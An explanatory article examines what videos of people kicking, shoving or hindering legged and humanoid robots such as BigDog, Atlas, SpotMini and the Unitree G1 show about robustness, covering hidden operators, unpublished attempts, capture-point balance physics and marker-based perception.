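# Videos of people interfering with robots, and what they show about robustness

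## Why robot makers film people interfering with their robots

Companies that build legged and humanoid robots often publish short videos in which a person interferes with a robot while it works. Usually, the robot is walking across a room or reaching for a box when an employee shoves it in the chest, knocks the box out of its hands or slides the box out of reach, using a hockey stick in several well-known clips. The robot staggers or stops, corrects itself and finishes the job. A disturbance is any outside change that a robot must cope with during a task, and a robot is robust if it keeps performing its task across a range of disturbances. Whether the robot in a video is robust, as many viewers will conclude, depends largely on things outside the frame, such as how many attempts came before the one shown and who, if anyone, was holding a remote control.

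### Three kinds of interference

People in these videos push the robot's body, disrupt its grasp or tool, or move or block its target.

A push to the body may be a kick, a shove with a stick or a tug on a rope while the robot climbs stairs. It threatens the robot's balance, and a robot that falls will usually not finish its task. Disrupting a grasp means, for example, knocking a box from the robot's hands or pushing its gripper aside as it closes on a door handle. The robot may be in no danger of falling, but its action has failed and it has to start again. Moving or blocking the target changes the scene without touching the robot. Someone slides the box along the floor, holds the door shut or closes the lid of the bin, and the robot's earlier estimate of where things are is now wrong.

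We distinguish these disturbances because they test different parts of the robot. BigDog, a four-legged robot from the 2000s, once climbed a pile of simulated rubble in the laboratory by sensing the ground only through its legs. A robot that works this way can have excellent balance but no way to notice that a box has moved. Some clips combine several kinds of interference, and some disturbances, such as a patch of ice, don't require a person.

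### BigDog and its successors

The practice is older than online video. Marc Raibert, who founded the American company Boston Dynamics in 1992, spent the 1980s building hopping and running robots at Carnegie Mellon University and then MIT. A photograph from those years shows a researcher pushing a one-legged hopping machine as it bounces on the spot. The photograph appears in Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues' *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot*, the company's own technical account of the robot that made such scenes famous.

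DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted BigDog to be a robotic pack mule for soldiers, according to DARPA's *BigDog*. It weighed about 109 kg, stood about a metre tall and ran on a two-stroke engine that made it sound like a motorcycle. In March 2008 a new video of it spread across the internet. John860 (2008), in *New BigDog Robot Video*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, picked out the moment when the robot slips on ice, nearly falls several times and then walks on. The same post mentioned that an older version had kept its balance after a strong kick two years earlier. Scientific American's *Military robot dog cannot be knocked down* identifies a different moment as the tensest, when a man walks into the frame and kicks the robot hard in the flank, and it stays on its feet.

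According to the technical account, BigDog carried about 50 sensors. Inertial sensors measured the body's tilt and acceleration, and joint sensors measured how the legs were moving and how much force they bore. The onboard computer used these readings to estimate how fast the body was moving sideways and how that speed was changing, so a kick to the flank showed up almost at once. The controller could then adjust the joint forces and foot placement to bring the body back under control. The company's earlier laboratory robots had also kept their balance by choosing where to put each foot, and BigDog's designers reused many of those ideas.

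An operator with a radio control unit usually steered BigDog, set its speed and told it when to stand, walk or trot. The onboard computer controlled the legs, including balance and the reflex response to a shove.

The same account is more modest than the magazine's headline, because the engineers had seen the rest of the testing as well as the video. Raibert and colleagues credited BigDog with a significant ability to keep its balance when outside forces disturbed it, but they also expected it to fall over in the field and planned to give the next version a way to get up again. BigDog had carried 154 kg on flat ground, but loads of 50 kg were more typical.

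Boston Dynamics continued to film people interfering with each new generation of its robots. Fortune's *5 things you need to know about the coolest company Google owns* (2015) reported on the first video of Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a St Bernard, and Discover's *This new four legged robot is basically invincible* expressed the hope that Spot would receive fewer kicks in future. A February 2016 video showed the humanoid Atlas being hindered with a hockey stick. Darrow's *Robot Lovers Say ‘Stop the Abuse!’* (2016) reported that this led people on social media to complain of bullying. In 2018 an employee hindered the smaller SpotMini as it opened a door. The Association for Advancing Automation's *Man With Hockey Stick Can’t Stop Boston Dynamics’ Atlas* describes a 2025 video in which an employee uses a hockey stick to shut a bin that a new electric Atlas is filling, then to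 drag the bin away. By then other humanoid makers were releasing similar videos, including the Chinese company Unitree, whose clips showed people kicking its G1.

### The reasons makers give

Engineers say they shove robots to test them. Kevin Blankespoor, one of the lead engineers at Boston Dynamics, said in CBS News' *Boston Dynamics* in 2021 that once a new capability works decently, the team pushes it to failure to find out how good a job they have really done. Douglas Stephen, a roboticist at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, says in Michigan Public's *Backflipping Robot Is A Giant Leap For Robot Kind* (2017) that a good hard shove is often the easiest way to check a robot's balance and recovery.

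Testing explains why robot makers push their robots, but not why they publish the videos. An engineer learns just as much from a push the public never sees, and probably learns most from the pushes that knock the robot over.

Raibert's company pushes its robots on film to show that they are balancing all the time, which viewers could not otherwise see. He gave this explanation at the end of a lecture at MIT around the start of 2018 (transcript titled *Marc Raibert*), after a child of six and a half asked why people push the robots, and he said the company was "kind of showing off."

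Marc Raibert traced the idea back to the 1980s in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Marc Raibert*). He said a video of his first three-dimensional hopping machine simply hopping was "a so what". If the video also included a couple of falls, viewers could see how easily the machine toppled and would appreciate what it was doing when it stayed up. He places the interference clips in the same tradition because they let people see the scope of the solution. But the two are less alike than he suggests, because a fall gives viewers some idea of where the machine's ability ends, whereas a shove that the robot survives shows only that the limit lies somewhere beyond that shove.

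Robot makers also film interference to show that the robot is not merely playing back a recorded motion. In the MIT lecture, Raibert showed several examples of robots coping with disturbances and called this probably the most important thing he had to show that evening. He said the company builds controllers that track how far they have got in a task and adjust, rather than controllers that do one particular thing. His engineering argument was that if the lowest layer of control absorbs disturbances, the planning software above it need not deal with every small detail of the real world.

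Boston Dynamics first got publicity by accident. Raibert told Simon (2018), in *How Boston Dynamics' Robot Videos Became Internet Gold*, that someone took the company's first video from its website and posted it elsewhere, and that it had 3.5 million views within weeks. AP's *Boston Dynamics' scary robot videos* gives a similar history from former employees. It reports that the company then started its own YouTube channel, and that by 2018 one of its 32 videos had nearly 30 million views. Raibert joked at MIT that professors count papers and citations, whereas his company counts YouTube hits and spoofs.

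Viewers' reactions also changed what the company filmed. Raibert said in the same lecture that viewers had called its staff robot abusers, so the company mostly stopped pushing robots in its videos. It scattered banana peels instead, which could make a robot fall without an employee touching it, and the ratio of likes to dislikes improved. The company therefore chose the disturbances in its videos partly for how they looked, which a test engineer would have no reason to consider.

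Fundraising is harder to document as a motive. Raibert did not mention it when the child asked him about the pushing, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Boston Dynamics had no outside investors until Google bought it in 2013, and DARPA often funded it. Raibert also knew early on that a demonstration could help bring in money. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and the computer-graphics pioneer Ivan Sutherland once carried the skeleton of a hopping robot into DARPA's offices in a suitcase, after which a programme manager sent him $250,000. Nobody filmed that demonstration or kicked the robot, so the story supports the motive only indirectly.

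### What may be controlling the robot

If a shove is meant to show that a robot's motion is not canned, it matters what else the motion could be, and roboticists have separate terms for the possibilities.

A policy is the program that turns sensor readings into robot actions. Engineers can write one by hand, but many policies today are neural networks that learned from examples. The Atlas that lost its bin in 2025 ran on a neural network policy that learned from human demonstrations. The robot's makers call this policy a large behavior model.

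Open-loop replay means playing back a recorded motion without using sensors to correct it. Raibert's example is dancing. He said that in almost all of the company's dance routines up to 2024, the robot followed a fixed timetable once someone pressed "go", without listening or watching. If a human partner missed a step, the robot would carry on. A legged robot still needs its sensors to stay upright while it dances, so only the choreography runs open-loop.

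Closed-loop control continually uses sensor readings to correct a robot's motion. When BigDog was kicked, for example, its sensors registered the sideways movement and its computer changed what the legs were doing. Under this definition, either a program or a person can make the corrections.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance. Boston Dynamics has tried a version in which the robot copies a human's movements, which Raibert described as using a human for part of the computing. If a box slides away, a teleoperator can see it move and guide the robot's arm after it, so a person makes the correction that a program would otherwise make.

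A robot is autonomous while it acts without a person controlling it. At MIT, Raibert showed SpotMini patrolling the company's offices with nobody driving it. Employees had taken the robot around the building beforehand so that it could record what the route looked like, but the patrol was still autonomous because nobody controlled the robot during it.

A robot can be autonomous in some respects and not in others, and this has caused misunderstanding. People criticised the BigDog videos because a human was driving. Raibert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he now understands that the critics were thinking about autonomy, while the company was thinking about mobility and wanted to show a machine getting up a hill on legs. Control was divided in the same way when CBS News visited in 2021. A technician steered Atlas with a remote control, and the robot's own computers kept it upright when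 people pushed it.

Robustness is how well a robot keeps performing its task across a stated range of disturbances. It is measured by the success rate, which is the share of all attempts in which the robot completes the task. Raibert said in his lecture that, in trials of delivering packages to houses, the robot could manage between 70 and 80 per cent of the kinds of stairs and entrances it met. This is close to a success rate across a range of conditions, but a full measure would also include how often the robot managed each kind.

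### From the clip to the claim

A viewer who watches BigDog take a kick and walk on may well reason like this. Somebody interfered with the robot. The robot carried on with its task all the same. Therefore the robot is robust. The evidence is a single event, and the conclusion is about a success rate over a whole range of disturbances. To get from one to the other the viewer has to assume four things, usually without noticing:

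1. The robot responded. Its own sensors and software produced the recovery, and no hidden operator did.
2. The clip is typical. The attempts that the company did not publish went about as well as the one that it did.
3. The conditions were as they appear. Nobody had prepared the robot, the objects or the room, or edited the footage, in a way that would change a viewer's judgement of how hard the task was.
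4. The interference stands for other interference. A robot that coped with this kick, or this closed lid, would also cope with disturbances that the video does not contain.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A robot might recover entirely on its own in an ordinary room, but only once in fifty attempts. Another might recover every time because a skilled operator is guiding its arms. Raibert told Simon that his company was "neither hiding anything nor faking anything". A candid maker can disclose who was in control, what happened in the unpublished attempts and what state the room was in, but candour cannot settle how the robot would respond to a disturbance that nobody has tried.

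## What staying upright after a shove shows

If the robot in a clip responded by itself, the clip is typical of its attempts, and the room was as ordinary as it looks, then what the robot shows by staying upright depends on how hard it was shoved and what it did to stay up. The physics of a falling body is simple enough that much of this can be worked out on paper.

Two-legged robots have only fairly recently become able to stay upright after a shove. Koolen (2011), in *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, observed that an unexpected push would easily topple most two-legged robots of the day. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), clips of humanoids falling over were still popular in 2015, when the four-legged Spot could already recover from hard kicks. A humanoid that keeps walking after a kick is therefore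 evidence of progress.

### Four ways to survive a push

The pressure under a robot's feet adds up to a single upward force, which acts at a point engineers call the centre of pressure. Because the feet can press on the floor but cannot pull on it, on flat ground this point always lies under the feet or in the area between them. A robot stands still when its centre of mass is directly above the centre of pressure. If a shove sends the body forward, the robot has to move the centre of pressure in front of the centre of mass so that the floor pushes the body back.

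The ankles alone can correct for a light push. The ankle motors press the toes down, the centre of pressure slides towards the toes, and the body slows and comes back. This stops working once the centre of pressure reaches the edge of the foot. If the motors press any harder, the heel lifts and the foot starts to tip.

The robot can withstand a slightly harder shove by swinging its torso or arms in the direction of the fall, as people do when they windmill their arms at the edge of a kerb. While the upper body's rotation speeds up, the feet push harder against the floor, and the floor pushes back harder on the robot. This helps only briefly, because the waist can bend only so far and the robot then has to stop the rotation. *Push Recovery of a Position-Controlled Humanoid Robot* (2017) presents a way to combine ankle and hip movements on robots whose motors accept target positions rather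 than target forces, as most humanoids' motors did at the time.

The robot has to step to recover from a harder push. Planting a foot further out lets the centre of pressure move there, and if one step doesn't stop the body, a second or third may.

As a last resort, a robot can fall and get up again. Koolen suggests that a robot needing many steps to stop might do better to accept the fall and switch to an emergency controller that protects itself and its surroundings. Whether a robot that falls has coped with the push depends on its task, since a fall delays a robot crossing an empty room by a few seconds but means failure for one carrying a tray of glasses.

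Some of these responses are easier to see than others. A viewer can easily count steps and falls, and can see a torso or an arm swing if the movement is large. Ankle corrections are almost invisible because they change only the pressure under a foot that stays in place. A robot that hardly moves when shoved may have excellent ankle control, or the shove may have been weak. Labeling the responses separately can also make them seem more distinct than they are. Many current controllers are neural networks that send targets to all the joints at once, so a single recovery may combine a slight ankle correction, a small arm movement and a hurried step.

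### The capture point

Roboticists use a simplified model called the linear inverted pendulum to work out whether a robot must take a step to stay upright after a push. Koolen takes the model from earlier work by Kajita and colleagues. The model replaces the robot with a single mass m on top of a weightless leg, which changes length to keep the mass at a constant height z.

Call the horizontal position of the mass x, its speed v and the position of the centre of pressure p. Because the mass never rises or sinks, the upward force on it must equal its weight, mg. The force from the leg points along the line from p to the mass, so its horizontal part is to its vertical part as (x − p) is to z. The horizontal force is therefore mg(x − p)/z, and dividing by m gives the acceleration:

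acceleration = ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/z)

The further the mass gets from the centre of pressure, the faster it accelerates away, so a fall starts slowly and ends quickly. How quickly it falls depends on ω, which is larger when the centre of mass is lower. This is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom.

The point ξ = x + v/ω moves at a speed of v plus the acceleration divided by ω, which equals ω(ξ − p) by the formula above. If the robot places its centre of pressure at ξ, the point stays still. Since v = ω(ξ − x), the mass then moves towards ξ more and more slowly and comes to rest above it. This point is called the capture point, the spot on the ground where the robot must put its foot to come to rest after a push. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) uses the same formula and concludes that the robot can recover without stepping as long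 as the capture point lies within the area that its feet cover.

A shove enters the calculation as an impulse, the force multiplied by the time it acts, in newton-seconds. An impulse J changes the speed of the mass by J/m. If the robot was standing still, the capture point therefore jumps by J/(mω). Let d be the distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the foot in the direction of the push. The robot can stay where it is as long as the jump is no longer than d, so the largest impulse it can absorb without a step is about:

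J = m·ω·d

For an 82 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor and 12 cm behind the tips of its toes, ω is the square root of 9.81/0.9, or about 3.3 per second. The largest push from behind that it can take without stepping is 82 × 3.3 × 0.12, or about 32 newton-seconds. A push of 20 newton-seconds gives the robot a speed of 0.24 m/s and moves the capture point forward about 7 cm, still under the foot. A push of 80 newton-seconds moves it about 30 cm, past the toes, and the robot has to step.

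The robot also has to step quickly, because the capture point keeps moving away from the centre of pressure while the foot is in the air. Suppose the robot presses as hard as it can on the toes of its standing foot and takes 0.3 seconds to swing the other one. By the time that foot lands, the capture point is about 59 cm from where the robot was standing, nearly double the original distance. A robot that reacts at once may therefore stay up after a shove that knocks over one that takes a few tenths of a second longer. If the capture point is out of the leg's reach, one step won't be enough.

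### Smaller robots, other directions

Most of the humanoids that people kick on film are much lighter than 82 kg. For a 32 kg robot with the same height and feet, the largest push it can take without stepping drops from 32 to about 13 newton-seconds. A 20 newton-second push moves its capture point 19 cm and forces a step.

A robot that light is usually shorter too. Lowering the centre of mass to 0.7 m raises ω to about 3.7 per second and brings the limit back up slightly, to 14 newton-seconds. If its feet are also shorter, so that d is 9 cm, the limit falls to 11 newton-seconds. The table keeps d at 12 cm and includes the masses of two robots from well-known kicking videos, 35 kg for Unitree's G1 and 42 kg for EngineAI's PM01. The centre-of-mass heights are assumptions, because neither company publishes the figure on its specification page.

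| Mass | Height of centre of mass | Largest impulse without a step | Capture point after 20 N·s | Capture point after 80 N·s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 kg | 0.9 m | 32 N·s | 7 cm | 30 cm |
| 42 kg | 0.7 m | 19 N·s | 13 cm | 51 cm |
| 35 kg | 0.7 m | 16 N·s | 15 cm | 61 cm |
| 32 kg | 0.7 m | 14 N·s | 17 cm | 67 cm |

A small robot may stagger from a shove that a large robot would absorb without moving its feet. Comparing how steady the robots look in two companies' videos is therefore close to meaningless unless the viewer allows for their mass.

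The direction of the shove matters almost as much. If the heel of the 82 kg robot is only 6 cm behind its centre of mass, the robot can absorb 16 newton-seconds from the front, half of what it can absorb from behind. A robot standing on one leg mid-kick has even less room at the sides. If the edge of its foot is 4 cm from its centre of mass, a 35 kg robot can absorb only about 5 newton-seconds from the side before it has to recover in some other way.

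The formula also assumes that the push is brief, like a kick. The 82 kg robot could indefinitely withstand a steady push of about 107 newtons at the height of its centre of mass by moving the pressure to the edge of its feet. Someone who leaned on it with 100 newtons for three seconds would deliver 300 newton-seconds, nearly ten times the limit for a kick, and the robot would not need to take a step.

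These figures are approximate. The pendulum has no torso or arms, and Koolen found that adding first a foot of finite size and then a swinging body let the model recover from a wider range of situations. A real robot may therefore do somewhat better than m·ω·d, or worse if its motors are weak or its software is slow.

In this model, a shop-window dummy with the same mass, height and feet would survive about the same push as a robot that uses only its ankles. The dummy would rock up onto its toes, which puts its centre of pressure at the edge of the foot, where a good ankle controller would have put it, and then drop back. So a robot that takes a light shove without stepping might have no balance control and simply be holding its joints stiff. A stagger is much better evidence than a steady stance that a motion isn't prerecorded, because no recording could contain a step to a place that depends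 on a push that hadn't happened yet.

### The kicks on Unitree's G1

Unitree lists its G1 humanoid at 1.32 m tall and about 35 kg with the battery. People had been kicking it on film for some time before its most famous beating. *China’s Unitree G1 becomes world's first humanoid robot to perform kip-up* (Anh and Ngo, 2025) describes a 54-second company video from March 2025 in which the robot springs from its back to its feet and also keeps its balance after a kick from behind.

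On 22 September 2025 Unitree posted a video of several people kicking and pushing a robot in what the company called "Anti-Gravity" mode. The post, which Robotic Gizmos reproduces, is little more than one sentence, in which Unitree says that stability is "greatly improved under any action sequence" and that the robot can quickly get up if it falls. IEEE RAS's *Video Friday*, a round-up of robotics clips, uses the same sentence as its caption.

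That claims an improvement, but the post does not give the earlier level of stability, the number of kicks or how hard they were. "Any action sequence" is also very broad. Someone standing squarely on two feet and someone halfway through a high kick have quite different margins, as the calculation for one leg shows, and a single video can cover only a few of the possible combinations. A small-print note in a G1 brochure from that April, Unitree (2025), said that some of the functions shown were still in development, though it did not refer to this mode in particular.

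Writers who watched the video described the robot differently. Robotic Gizmos found it very hard to knock down, while TweakTown's *Engineers demonstrate how to spartan kick their humanoid robot* describes engineers taking a run-up and repeatedly kicking it to the ground. Both accounts may be right, since the video advertises both staying up and getting up, but the two abilities should be scored separately. A robot that falls at every hard kick but gets up within a second or two resists pushes poorly and recovers from falls very well.

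Stuff also distinguishes between the kicking, when the robot reacts and resets in real time, and the martial arts routines that follow, which look pre-programmed and leave little room for reaction. The robot's recovery is evidence of closed-loop balance while it is being kicked, but doesn't show how much it would adapt its choreography if a sparring partner moved to the wrong place.

A university laboratory's footage of the same model had gone viral a few days before Unitree's post. Ngo (2025), in *China’s humanoid robot withstands martial arts kicks in viral ‘violence test’ video*, reports that researchers at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen had a G1 performing kicks under remote control when it slipped on a carpet and collapsed. It sprang back up and then withstood about nine strong kicks from a demonstrator, swaying and sometimes losing its footing. This clip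 is more informative than most because it includes a failure, which was caused by a slip on carpet rather than by one of the demonstrator's kicks.

### EngineAI's shove footage

EngineAI, another Chinese company, had released a similar video of its PM01 humanoid by late February 2026. eWeek's *This Chinese Humanoid Robot Gets Pushed, Kicked, and Still Keeps Dancing* (2026) describes the robot dancing until people deliberately push and kick it off balance. Ngo (2026), in *China’s compact humanoid robot demonstrates human-like balance*, adds that the robot adjusts its posture and is moving again within seconds, and that a separate sequence shows it getting up from flat on its back. Accounts differ on whether the kicks knocked it down. eWeek reports that it avoided a complete fall, whereas Supercar Blondie's *This new compact humanoid from China literally gets up* says that it mostly stayed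 up but that kicks did put it on the floor.

EngineAI gives the PM01's height as 1.40 m and its weight as about 42 kg including the battery. It also lists a handheld remote control and says that the robot's neural network learned in simulation from motion-capture data. Fox News, however, describes the PM01 as just under four feet tall and about 17.6 pounds lighter than an 88-pound sibling, which implies a weight of roughly 32 kg. The manufacturer's figure is the better one to use. With the foot size assumed in the table, the no-step limit is 19 newton-seconds at 42 kg but 14 at 32 kg, so a viewer relying on the Fox News figure would underestimate the limit by about a quarter.

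Fox News also explains that the robot recalculates its centre of mass and adjusts its joint torques when someone shoves it. This fairly describes balance controllers in general, but the article gives no measurement of the shoves. Fox News also reports that EngineAI answered accusations of computer-generated imagery by releasing footage of a different robot, the T800, in physical contact with the company's chief executive. Such footage may settle whether a robot exists, but it doesn't show how hard a push the PM01 can take.

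The PM01's ability to recover can reportedly be switched off. According to a social media post relayed in gentic.news' *EngineAI PM01 Humanoid Falls During Filming, Demonstrates Manual Push-Recovery Mode* (2026), a reporter from the broadcaster CGTN lightly kicked the robot before its push-recovery mode was on, and it fell. Operators then turned the mode on, and it recovered smoothly. The site labels its article as AI-generated, and the post is its only evident source, so this is weak evidence. If the report is right, the same robot could stay up or fall after the same kick depending on a setting that viewers can't see.

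### What the camera leaves out

A viewer who knew the robot's mass and height and the video's frame rate could roughly estimate the impulse of a kick from the footage. If a 35 kg robot's body moves off at 1 m/s, for example, the kick delivered about 35 newton-seconds. The estimate would be crude because a glancing kick can look much like a square one, and movement towards or away from a single camera is hard to measure. Part of a kick to the head or shoulder also goes into turning the robot, and the feet brace against the floor during the contact.

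Even a good estimate of the impulse leaves the force and the contact time unknown. A force of 350 newtons for a tenth of a second and one of 700 newtons for half as long have the same impulse, but the second is harder on the joints and gives the software less time to react while the foot is still in contact. A force sensor between the person and the robot would measure both, and instrumented tests exist for this purpose.

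Floor friction is the other unknown, because a floor's appearance on video is a poor guide to how slippery it is. In the pendulum model, the sideways force on the foot divided by the downward force equals the horizontal distance between the foot and the centre of mass divided by the height of the centre of mass. When the 82 kg robot lands its foot 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass, the coefficient of friction must be at least 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. Rubber on dry concrete provides more than enough friction for this, but ice provides too little. Longer steps need more friction, so a robot running the same software may recover from a kick on a laboratory mat but slip and fall on a polished floor.

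### Balance is separate from the task

At face value, a clip of a humanoid staggering after a kick but staying up shows that the robot measured its own motion and got a foot to a useful place in time. It shows this for one push, of unknown size, on one floor. The result still matters because a robot that couldn't do this would be of little use outside a safety cage. The footage also sets a minimum for the robot's balance, though nobody can put a number on it.

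The clip shows almost nothing about the robot's perception. Balance doesn't require a laser scanner or depth camera, and nothing in Unitree's caption supports TweakTown's claim that the G1's stability comes from them. The capture point formula uses only the robot's own position, speed and height. Cameras become important when some places are unsafe to step on. Koolen's example is a person who slips while crossing a pond on stepping stones and then has to find a stone in the right place. On the bare floor of a typical kicking video, any spot is safe to step on, so the robot can recover without information about its surroundings.

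A recovery also doesn't show who is deciding what the robot does. Balance can run automatically beneath a human operator's commands, as it did in BigDog. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a recent version in the company's humanoid, Digit. A neural network with fewer than a million parameters, trained for decades of simulated time over three or four days, works as an "always on" layer. It accepts target positions for the hands and torso and takes the steps needed to reach them without falling. The targets can come from planning software, a language model or a person with a controller, and the network balances the robot the same way in every case. When the researchers in Shenzhen kicked a robot that had just been under remote control, its reflexes still worked.

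Most learned walking controllers follow a target speed. After a shove, such a robot is left standing in a new place, and a planner or an operator has to bring it back. Agility says it wanted a controller that follows a target position instead, so that the robot returns to its spot by itself. On film, a robot returning by itself looks just like one that somebody is steering back, so a video of the return can't rule out a hidden operator.

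Manipulation is a separate skill from balance. Understanding AI accepts that nobody was teleoperating Unitree's robots when they danced, but argues that the dances reveal little about useful work, because most physical labour involves handling objects, which is much harder to train. A 2025 Scientific American article on why a robot that excels at parkour couldn't wash the dishes gave part of the reason, which is that simulated practice is unreliable for details such as friction and squishy materials. A balance controller mostly has to deal with the ground and one body that its makers know precisely, while a robot washing dishes has to handle whatever is in the sink. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports that speakers at a conference that December warned against being dazzled by videos of humanoids running, flipping and kickboxing.

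Viewers infer general competence from balance partly because of the robot's shape. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica in *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dancing robot arm may just seem cool, while a humanoid doing the same dance invites more misleading assumptions. A humanoid that recovers from a kick probably has the same effect, because a person who could do that could also see who kicked them, pick up a dropped cup and decide not to hit back.

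Two accidents involving the G1 show that a robot can have one of these abilities without the other. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records that a G1 kicked an engineer while it was imitating human movements in real time. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that another G1 hit a child in the stomach while performing a spin kick at a public show in Xinjiang in 2026. The child was not seriously injured, and engineers said the robot had functioned "as intended." A spin kick requires difficult balancing, and after the impact the robot was still on its feet and backing away.

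## What recovering a knocked-away box or a moved target shows

A robot can recover from a kick with no information about the room, but to pick up a box that someone has moved, it has to find the box again. Videos in which a person interferes with the task can therefore show more than videos of shoves alone. Boston Dynamics made two of the best-known examples, one with a humanoid in 2016 and one with a four-legged robot in 2018.

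### Atlas and the box

Boston Dynamics released its video of a new, lighter Atlas on 23 February 2016, according to Vision Systems Design's *Boston Dynamics introduces next generation Atlas humanoid robot* (2016). Science Space Robots' *New Atlas Robot Pushed, Prodded and Teased in Boston Dynamics Tests* (2016) describes the scenes in order. Atlas pushes open a door, walks through snowy woods, where it slips and rights itself, and then stacks 10 lb boxes on a shelf. A man with a hockey stick knocks a box out of its hands and pushes Atlas backwards, but the robot stays on its feet. When Atlas tries to pick up the box, he slides it just out of reach, and he does this again each time the robot follows. Eventually he stops and Atlas picks up the box. In the last scene, the man shoves Atlas with a long wooden pole and it falls on its face. It then gets up, opens the door and leaves.

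Meyer (2016) wrote in Fortune's *Watch Google's Next-Gen Humanoid Robot Behave Alarmingly Like a Human* that Atlas can figure out where a moved box has gone. MIT Technology Review's *The Latest Boston Dynamics Creation Escapes the Lab, Roams the Snowy Woods* calls the robot's getting up after a shove from behind most impressive, and says such resilience had been almost unheard of a few months earlier.

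Ackerman (2016), in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, was just as enthusiastic but less sure how much the robot was doing by itself. The lidar, a spinning laser scanner in its head, seemed to be still for much of the outdoor walk, so he thought someone was probably driving the robot. Some of the box lifting looked autonomous to him, but he wanted to know what was going on behind the scenes while Atlas stacked the shelves. He also noticed several layers of mats where the robot fell and warned that one video doesn't reveal much about overall robustness. By 24 February Raibert had told the magazine more about how his team built the robot, but Ackerman's article still doesn't establish how much of its behavior was autonomous.

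The company's caption also omits who or what was controlling the robot in each scene, though it lists the robot's sensors, height and weight. The caption appears on HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Atlas, The Next Generation*, a page that collects forum comments about the video.

Several commenters noticed black-and-white square patterns on the box the man slides around. One identified them as AprilTags, markers a computer can easily pick out of a camera image. Another pointed out that the boxes Atlas had stacked earlier had none. The commenters are anonymous, but there is some support from the tags' developers. In *AprilTag 2*, Wang and Olson list locating objects for Boston Dynamics' Atlas among the tags' uses, although they don't name the video. Atlas most likely used the tags to find the box.

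A visible marker doesn't prove that a robot relies on it, because some markers have other purposes. The Robot Report quotes a 2018 caption in which Boston Dynamics explained that the QR codes in a SpotMini video were there to measure performance and that the robot did not navigate by them. But Hackaday's *Atlas is back with some new moves* (2018) reports that the company's caption for a later Atlas video described the robot using machine vision to locate markers on the obstacles it jumped over.

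If Atlas did use the tag, finding the box again was the easy part of the task. Software can calculate a tag's position and orientation from a single image if the tag's size is known. Wang and Olson's software took about 22 milliseconds to search a small image, and it wrongly reported a tag only six times in about 421,000 photographs that contained none. They describe such markers as a simplifying assumption used in place of more sophisticated perception. Atlas still had to walk to the box, bend down and grasp it, but the scene shows almost nothing about whether it could have recognised an ordinary box on a cluttered floor.

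Getting up from the floor also takes less perception than it may appear to. An inertial sensor can detect that the body is face down, and a stored series of arm and leg movements can then raise it, with some corrections for balance. The robot doesn't have to locate anything. The fall is the only scene in the video that shows a limit to the robot's balance.

### SpotMini at the door

In February 2018 Boston Dynamics posted a video of one SpotMini opening a door for another. It had 8.3 million views within nine days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *People freaked out after robot dogs opened a door* (2018). The company then released a sequel in which a man tries to stop a single SpotMini from getting through a door.

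*Boston Dynamics robot fights back against armed man to open door* (Sulleyman, 2018) describes a man trying to stop a robot from opening a door. He first uses a hockey stick to keep the robot's hand away from the handle. The robot gets hold of the handle anyway, turns it and pulls, and he tries to push the door shut. The robot flings the door open and heads for the gap. He grabs a strap at its rear and drags it backwards while its legs scrabble and its arm reaches out to hold the door. When he lets go, the robot steps into position, grasps and turns the handle again, opens the door and walks through.

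This time the company explained in the video's caption who was in control. Crowe (2018), in *Boston Dynamics’ SpotMini Robot Fends off Human to Open Door*, reproduced the caption in full and called it candid for such a tight-lipped company. A person out of shot drives the robot up to the door, points its hand at the handle and gives a "GO" command, "both at the beginning of the video and again at 42 seconds." The company says the robot proceeds without help after each command. A camera in the hand finds the handle, and cameras on the body check whether the door is open and guide the robot through. Other software handles walking and balance, and adjusts the robot's behaviour when progress gets off track.

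The order of events suggests that SpotMini returns to the handle, after the man drags it away, when it gets the second command at 42 seconds. If so, a person restarted the robot in what looks like its most impressive recovery, where it seems to remember what it was doing and start again. The caption doesn't make clear whether the person also drove the robot back to the door and aimed its hand again, or only repeated the command. The Philadelphia Inquirer's summary mentions only one "Go" command, so its readers would have concluded that the robot did everything after the first few seconds by itself.

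By the company's account, the robot dealt autonomously with the blocked hand and the pushed door, and it braced itself against the strap. The caption does not support the claim that it found its own way back to the task. Raibert later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that pulling on the rope disrupts the robot's navigation, and a person may have solved that problem for it.

### Detect, locate, choose, act

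To recover a box that someone has knocked away, a robot has to detect the change, locate the box again, choose what to do next and do it. It has to keep repeating these steps because the person with the hockey stick may interfere again.

Boston Dynamics' *Making Atlas see the world* explains how engineers built such a loop for the newer electric Atlas, which moves car parts between shelving units. Sensors in the joints measure where the grippers are. Once Atlas is holding a part, the software can predict the part's position as the arm moves, even when the cameras can't see it. A mismatch between the prediction and the measurements indicates that the part has slipped.

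The software locates a shelving unit by finding its corners in the camera image and calculating which position of the unit would line up the corners of a stored model with them. In the company's video, an engineer moves a unit behind Atlas. The software detects that the unit has moved, updates the unit's position and replans the movement. If Atlas fails to insert a part in its slot and drops it, the robot can search the floor for the part and pick it up.

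The system Atlas uses to track parts needs a computer model of each one. The company reports that the system works reliably on hundreds of factory parts that its staff have modelled in advance. A video of Atlas picking up a dropped part doesn't show whether it could do the same with a part that nobody has modelled.

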